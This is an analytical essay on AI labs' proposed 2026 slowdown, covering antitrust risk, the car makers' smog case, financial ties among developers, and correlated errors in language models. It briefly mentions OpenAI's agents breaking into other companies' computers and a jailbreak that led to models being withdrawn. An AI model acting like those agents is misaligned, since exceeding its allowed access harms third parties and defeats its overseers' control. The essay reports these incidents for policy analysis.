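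*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies this to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If one developer's model fails, for example because it can help somebody design a virus, the developer stops work on it and notifies its competitors, who stop work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. A competitor's customers would then wait longer for a better product because of another company's test result, and they would have good reason to call this an agreement to limit output.

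The risk depends on the design. The middle column of this table follows Felstead, and the last column shows how well each version would probably work.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone when to stop | Low, since nobody has agreed to anything | Small, since competitors can carry on |
| Each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Moderate, since one company's failure still stops another's work | Larger, if all the leaders sign |
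| Developers sign an agreement with checks and penalties | High, since a court might condemn it automatically | Larger still, but only for those who sign |
| Congress orders developers to stop at certain thresholds | Little, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Largest within the United States |

Commitments, notification, inspection and penalties keep a slowdown in place, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed, so a lawyer and a safety researcher would give opposite advice about them.

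A safety argument might not help in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public better. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive when the argument concerns AI, since most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not parties to the transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, and a winning plaintiff can collect triple damages.

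### The exemption and the lawsuit

Companies and legislators were discussing several antitrust exemptions in 2026. In July Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would let AI companies share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. For example, a developer could warn others that hackers had found a way round its safeguards. As Mills describes it, the bill would not protect an agreement about how fast to train models. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had also tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill.

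Amodei asked in his essay for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, preferably with the government as mediator. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them coordinate a slowdown. These requests are very different. Companies that discuss how to test a model don't limit anyone's output, and their discussions might well be lawful under the rule of reason without any waiver.

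Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI would go ahead without an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains how they built the case without leaked emails. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies on X as acceptance. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and Altman's decision to proceed without one as evidence of intent.

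The consumers who sued do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and sincerity would be no defence if a court treated the agreement as automatically illegal. They would have more trouble proving that there was an agreement at all. Musk and Hassabis endorsed an argument, but neither promised to delay a model or named a date. Altman promised to admit evaluators, which does not limit output. To win, the plaintiffs would need evidence of something closer to a commitment, which seems likelier to come from the weeks of private talks that Lehane mentioned than from the posts on X.

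Even a weak lawsuit may change how companies behave. If a company can expect its public request for legal advice to appear in a complaint, it has a reason to make the next request privately or avoid the subject. This could be the worst result for outsiders, because the companies would keep talking but reveal less about what they had agreed.

### Moats, China and self-regulation

President Trump rejected the proposal. He said that slowing down would give China an advantage, and on 14 September he called the idea a "sick conspiracy". His administration described the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep smaller competitors out. These objections are slightly at odds, because the first treats a slowdown as a loss for American developers and the second as a gain. They could both be right if the leading companies lost ground to China but gained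 protection at home.

Mills reports a related criticism, that the proposals are partly designed to entrench the largest developers, and mentions Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, in connection with it. The criticism is stronger against common standards than against slowing down. If only the leaders slowed down, Cohere would have a better chance of catching them. But if the leaders wrote standards that suited their own staff and budgets, and the government made everyone comply, Cohere would have to pay to meet them. Amodei usually replies that he favours exemptions for smaller companies. That would answer Gomez as long as Cohere stays below the threshold for exemption, but a successful challenger would eventually cross it.

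David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know their call for a slowdown was "another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. This is a useful test, and the companies partly passed it. Both voluntarily admitted evaluators, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. But Sacks also believed that slowing down would let China catch up, so by his own reasoning, a company that did so would have harmed the country.

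Writers who distrust concentrated business power objected from the other direction. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the requested exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race for customers and investors makes serious harm more likely. But he asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that when Anthropic proposed to slow down, it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

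Antitrust lawyers have a good economic reason to be suspicious of an agreement to slow down. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training and each have half the customers. If only one halves its spending, it falls behind and loses customers, but if both do, each keeps its share and saves $5 billion a year while customers wait longer for better models. The companies would save the same amount whether they were worried about safety or only wanted to spend less, so an outsider can't infer their motives from the savings. In practice, Meta and the Chinese developers would stay outside the agreement and win customers from those inside, making it less attractive as a cartel and less effective as a safety measure.

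Felstead supports a narrow protection and opposes a general exemption. He would like the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when they would judge a safety agreement by the rule of reason, which was already the subject of a public inquiry they had opened. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put much the same choice to its contributors, asking whether existing law already recognised genuine safety cooperation well enough. Guidance would help with shared tests and warnings. A statute seems much better for a real slowdown, because legislators would set the terms in public and every developer above the threshold would have to obey.

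### The car makers and smog

American companies have previously used cooperation on a public danger to avoid competing over it. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging a conspiracy over pollution controls that dated back to 1953, when Los Angeles had severe smog. The companies had promised to research the problem together and share their patents without charge. According to the government, they had also agreed that no company should gain a competitive advantage by solving the problem first, and that they would install new controls only on dates they had all accepted.

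California exposed part of the difficulty before the lawsuit did. In 1964 the car makers said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices made by independent firms, which under California law made controls compulsory on 1966 models. Within about two months the car makers announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment. The regulator and a few outside suppliers had shown that earlier controls were feasible, which the four large rivals had not told the public.

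The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting anything. They promised not to restrain competition over pollution controls, made patents available without royalties, and accepted limits on joint statements to regulators about emission standards. New York City and other critics objected to the settlement because a trial would have brought out more evidence.

The car makers allegedly delayed the safeguard while they kept selling the dangerous product. Amodei proposes nearly the reverse, which is to delay the dangerous product while the safeguards catch up. An agreement that sincerely did this would be much easier to defend.

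But his second step combines limits on progress with "common safety standards", and these could work like the car makers' agreement. Suppose all the leading developers told Congress that nobody would be able to reliably detect deception in a model before 2029. Legislators could not easily contradict them. If one developer found a way by 2027, common standards might give it less reason to say so, especially if the method was expensive and the others did not want to pay for it. Any exemption should cover agreements to delay a risky model, but not agreements about how good a safeguard may be, when a company may announce one, or what the companies tell regulators. Developers could agree on a minimum, but each should stay free to exceed it and embarrass the others by doing so.

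The car case also suggests that the embedded evaluators would need independence from the developers. The independent device makers could contradict the industry because they had their own products and a regulator that would test them. An evaluator that depends on the developer for access, and whose report the developer may redact, would be less able to say that a safeguard was ready two years ago.

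### Learning from evidence or choosing the terms

The events of 2026 fit two quite different accounts. In the more hopeful one, rivals saw evidence and changed their minds. Altman, who had been a leading advocate of faster progress, became more cautious after his own company's agents broke into other companies' computers. Amodei argued that every developer should act as if the incident had been its own, and he referred readers to an investigation by METR. Lindblom thought mistakes should work this way, with one party's failure leading others to change course before they repeated it. Altman also gave up taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying that it had too much safety work to do, although a company with a recent security scandal may have had other reasons to wait.

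The other account explains the endorsements by political pressure. They came 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "not on its terms". On this account, the companies would rather invite outside evaluators than face inspectors they cannot refuse.

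Later events partly support this account. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Within 17 days, a call for governments to help limit the speed of AI had led to a promise of self-regulation with no limit on speed. The federal bill that Anthropic was circulating privately that autumn also left out pacing.

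But in November, after the immediate political danger had passed, Amodei asked for a legal limit on the speed of AI development, which a company that only wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to do. He may have been both frightened by the evidence and anxious to shape the rules. These motives lead to different behaviour only when companies face a strict, enforceable rule that is likely to pass, and by December they had not faced one.

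The change began when OpenAI's agents caused an accident that alarmed people and outside evaluators investigated it. Employees of several companies signed the July statement before their chief executives agreed on anything like it, and Coxon then made the subject famous. None of this required one developer to criticise another. The companies' leaders were already moving in the same direction. The Anthropic Institute had made its offer in June, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules a few days before Amodei's essay, so Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing more than the content.

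Rivals were important in spreading the idea. Each chief executive could endorse a slowdown more safely once another had done so, and a legislator who doubted the danger had to explain why four competitors would all exaggerate it. But Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown. Lindblom's account of grand issues would not have predicted that leading developers would divide openly over how fast to develop AI.

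The government's reaction fits his theory better. Trump defended the industry's expansion even when some of its leaders asked for restraint, and nobody had to lobby him against the slowdown because he already considered the race with China his responsibility.

The people who would be affected by the pace of AI development had little part in choosing it. Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how AI is used and that a slower pace would give it more time to deliberate. But the evaluators' job is to check whether models are under control and whether companies keep their safety promises, not to find out how a year of faster or slower deployment would affect translators or people who confide in a chatbot every night. In *Buist*, four consumers are asking a court to protect their interest in faster improvement, while people who might need more time have no comparable case to bring.

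## What the rivals share, and how far their judgements are independent

Four competing developers endorsed a slower pace within a single day in September 2026. If each had reached that view separately, their agreement would be good evidence that the danger is real. It would be weaker evidence if they had learned from the same people, depended on the same suppliers and read the same research. Shared background matters even more when rivals all overlook something, because mutual adjustment relies on participants who differ enough that one notices what the rest miss.

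### How much five opinions are worth

Suppose *n* judges each estimate the same thing, such as the chance that a new model will cause serious harm within a year. Their errors average out to zero over many such questions and have the same variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1 they are identical. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of

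σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* fully independent judges has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five developers are equivalent to 5/1.8, or about 2.8, independent judges if *r* is 0.2, and to 5/3, or about 1.7, if *r* is 0.5. Each additional developer adds less, and the total can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 in the first case and 2 in the second. A hundred developers with a correlation of 0.5 would be equivalent to just under two independent judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind for information sources in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and they warn that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

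Nobody has measured *r* for companies' judgements about policy, so these numbers illustrate the problem but do not estimate its size. Measuring it would require many questions with known answers, and most policy questions never get a known answer. Figures from other fields vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters, while INSEAD Knowledge mentions research in which managers' sales forecasts had an average correlation of 0.6.

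The formula can overstate how much averaging helps. If all five developers underestimate a risk because they all profit from deployment, averaging their opinions does not reduce that bias, whatever the value of *r*.

It also describes averaging, whereas Lindblom's process needs only one party to notice a harm and object. Suppose each of five developers has an even chance of missing a particular harm. If they judge independently, all five miss it about 3 per cent of the time. If instead they share a single judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, the correlation between their judgements is 0.5, and all five miss the harm about 27 per cent of the time. Adding more developers of the same kind could not bring this below 25 per cent.

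### Investors, chips and cloud computing

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026) notes that agreements with Amazon and Google tie Anthropic to large-scale computing. Amazon and Google also develop their own models. The table combines terms from the filing with ties the companies have announced since 2024.

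| Supplier or investor | Ties to Anthropic | Ties to other developers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Invests in it; sells it chips and cloud computing | Develops Gemini; began supplying OpenAI with cloud computing in 2025 |
| Amazon | Invests in it, with a stake capped at 12 per cent; sells it chips and cloud computing | Agreed in November 2025 to sell OpenAI $38 billion of computing |
| Microsoft | Agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion and to sell it $30 billion of computing | Held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025 |
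| Nvidia | Agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion | Has invested in OpenAI and xAI and sells chips to most of the industry |
| Broadcom | $42 billion of notes cover its chip rent | Helps Google design AI chips; agreed in October 2025 to do the same for OpenAI |

In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the investors had rights to a share of revenue and some rights to be consulted, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The investors could also receive sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not get. The staff worried mainly about competition, but this access also matters for independence, since companies that see each other's plans may come to think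 alike. Some terms have since loosened. OpenAI, for example, no longer has to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing.

Funding terms could influence a developer's judgement without any investor giving an order. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If it does, delaying a model could cost Anthropic some of that funding as well as sales. The Broadcom notes carry 9 per cent interest, which compounds instead of being due in cash, so a debt of $42 billion would grow by nearly $3.8 billion in its first year.

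Anthropic has promised to spend far more than this. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) highlights a figure of $441 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The two presumably count different contracts. Either sum is several times the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand, so the company has to keep increasing its sales. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. A few weeks later, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. These positions are compatible, because Anthropic also said that the whole industry would have to slow down together, but they show that it thinks it has little room to act alone.

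Other terms protect Anthropic's independence. Its founders hold a special class of shares that should let them run the company more or less indefinitely, and the company brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. The companies have also disagreed in public despite their financial ties. Google opposed the Massachusetts rules that Anthropic supported, and Amazon reportedly told the government about the jailbreak that got Anthropic's newest models withdrawn.

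Stock market listings may give the rivals more owners in common. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, sold shares in June 2026, and investors expect OpenAI to follow Anthropic in 2027. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Goldman Sachs leads all three offerings. Once the companies are listed, index funds will probably own shares in all of them. A shareholder with shares in all the competitors gains little when one of them persuades the public that chatbots are harmful.

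### Staff and training

The companies also share people. Amodei worked at Google and OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021 with other former OpenAI employees. Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind and later went to Microsoft. Ilya Sutskever studied under Geoffrey Hinton and worked at Google before helping to start OpenAI. When Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the lab's chief scientist had helped create ChatGPT. The leading language models also all build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017.

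People with this common background tend to use the same benchmarks and worry about the same dangers. The developers' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which computer scientists can test in a laboratory. Few of the people who write them are trained to study labour markets, loneliness or how a ministry loses the ability to do its own work. A new company staffed from the old ones would probably lack the same expertise.

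But researchers also move because they disagree. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning advanced models, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and then joined Anthropic. Jacob Coxon could accuse two companies of the same recklessness because he had worked at both. Moves between companies therefore spread common habits but also produce some of the best-informed critics, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

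### The case that the market is varied

Some writers think worries about concentration are overblown. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, describes the partnerships as a sensible division of labour in which large platforms supply money and computers and smaller companies supply ideas. Developers usually deal with several platforms, so no single one can easily cut them off. Barnett also argues that leaders in digital markets often fall quickly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone. On this view, partnerships help new developers enter the market, and regulators who intervene before anyone has shown harm risk blocking that entry.

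Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, told Congress much the same. Eleven developers around the world had built models at the level of GPT-4 in 2024, and the largest cloud provider had only about 30 per cent of its market. He thought overregulation was the main threat to this competition, because compliance costs burden small companies most.

Both are persuasive about prices and products. A developer with several suppliers is also freer to go against the wishes of one of them. But the same non-exclusive deals give a few suppliers a stake in several rivals, and everyone in a fiercely competitive market can still want to deploy quickly. The number of developers matters less than it seems to. Going from 5 developers to 11 would raise the equivalent number of independent judges from 2.8 to 3.7 if *r* is 0.2, but only from 1.7 to 1.8 if *r* is 0.5.

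The better argument that developers' judgements vary is that companies with different products have disagreed over advertising, open weights and state laws. Their positions often followed what they sold, but the disagreements at least show that the correlation between their judgements is well below 1. Their judgements vary less on questions where their business models all favour the same answer.

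### Whether their models make the same mistakes

Researchers can measure shared errors much more easily in language models than in companies. Two developers might sell similar models and still disagree about a law, so errors shared by their models are at most an indirect sign of how alike the companies' judgements are. But these errors matter in themselves, because people use one model to check another, and developers use models to grade safety tests.

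Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

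Three studies from 2026 measured correlations directly: Spiro's, Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim's *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. The second and third use the formula given above, and the last row of the table shows the formula applied to Spiro's result.

| Study | Models | Task | Average *r* | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine, from seven model families | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
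| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways | Picking the better of two answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Picking the better of two answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Kohli compared nine models with the majority view of 100 people on each of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. The most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. By a rough estimate, panels of human annotators were twice as independent as the models.

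The three frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested were each right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made the same error almost eight times as often as independent models would have. A user who asks all three therefore gets good answers, but the models' agreement is much weaker confirmation than agreement among three independent models would be.

Spiro's figure is the least reliable guide, although it rests on 568 questions with known outcomes. Some of the correlation between the models' errors comes from events that nobody could have predicted, just as two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will make the same error however it lands. But the three models did share a real fault, because all of them overestimated how often the answer would be yes. Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT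 appeared, but the test was too small to detect a modest effect.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge this whole line of research in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Models may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, just as two students who both fail the hardest questions in an exam have not necessarily copied from each other. When they reanalysed data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question, the apparent excess agreement shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it reversed. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so the criticism comes partly from within the original team.

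Jo and colleagues show that the difficulty adjustment hides any blind spot shared by all the models in a sample, because it classifies the questions those models miss as hard. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost unrelated.

One way to address this is to measure difficulty from outside the group. Kohli measured it by disagreement among the human annotators and found that it explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5 per cent with a finer scale. Hossain and colleagues measured it by the errors of the open-weight models and found that adjusting for it hardly changed the correlation between frontier models on their main test. Shared errors therefore seem real, though their extent depends on the task and the method. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes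 that counting providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is.

Agreement among models isn't always harmful. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if each employer had ranked people at random. But 20 employers with perfect judgement would all have rejected the same 75 per cent. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes rejection by every employer more likely, and conclude that the usual objections to it are weaker than critics suppose. Agreement harms applicants when the models all wrongly rank people like them low, because applying to another employer then doesn't help.

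### What people outside the industry supply

Hossain and colleagues found that a panel gains more independence from a different kind of judge than from another similar one. Six frontier models were together equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Adding five much weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.8, because the weak models seldom made the same mistakes as the strong ones. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models alone. If companies resemble models in this respect, a government might learn more from a less expert outsider than from a sixth developer.

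*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what outsiders contribute. When a US federal agency plans a rule or wants information, it usually opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can send comments. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 dockets on AI, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

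Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation, and individuals cited the fewest of all. A business comment of typical length cited about 4 sources. A trade association comment of the same length would cite nearly 7, and one from a civil society group or a university more than 9. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles about eight times as often, and civil society groups cited every kind of source at least twice as often.

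This is evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match, at least in written comments. It also shows that people outside the industry already give regulators a good deal of research. But it is limited evidence about frontier developers, because the study's business category covers every kind of company, and OpenAI or Anthropic might cite far more than the average firm. Companies may also leave citation to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did.

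Counting citations is also an imperfect way to measure evidence. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources or whether regulators learned from them. A developer that described an unpublished test of its own model might cite nothing and still tell an agency something that no university could. Anthropic's 2025 test of DeepSeek's R1 was useful in this way. Outsiders cannot replace this knowledge, but they can supply wage records, long-term studies of users, legal analysis and first-hand experience of being affected by AI.

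The study hardly covers that last kind of evidence. Tran and colleagues left out near-identical comments from organised campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, including 8,327 from individuals. In one pair of the campaign comments, an artist in the animation industry and the owner of a small animation business wrote that AI companies had trained on their work without permission or payment and were selling the results to their clients. They could tell who was taking their customers without citing a study, just as Lindblom's residents could tell how they would be affected from the notice to leave.
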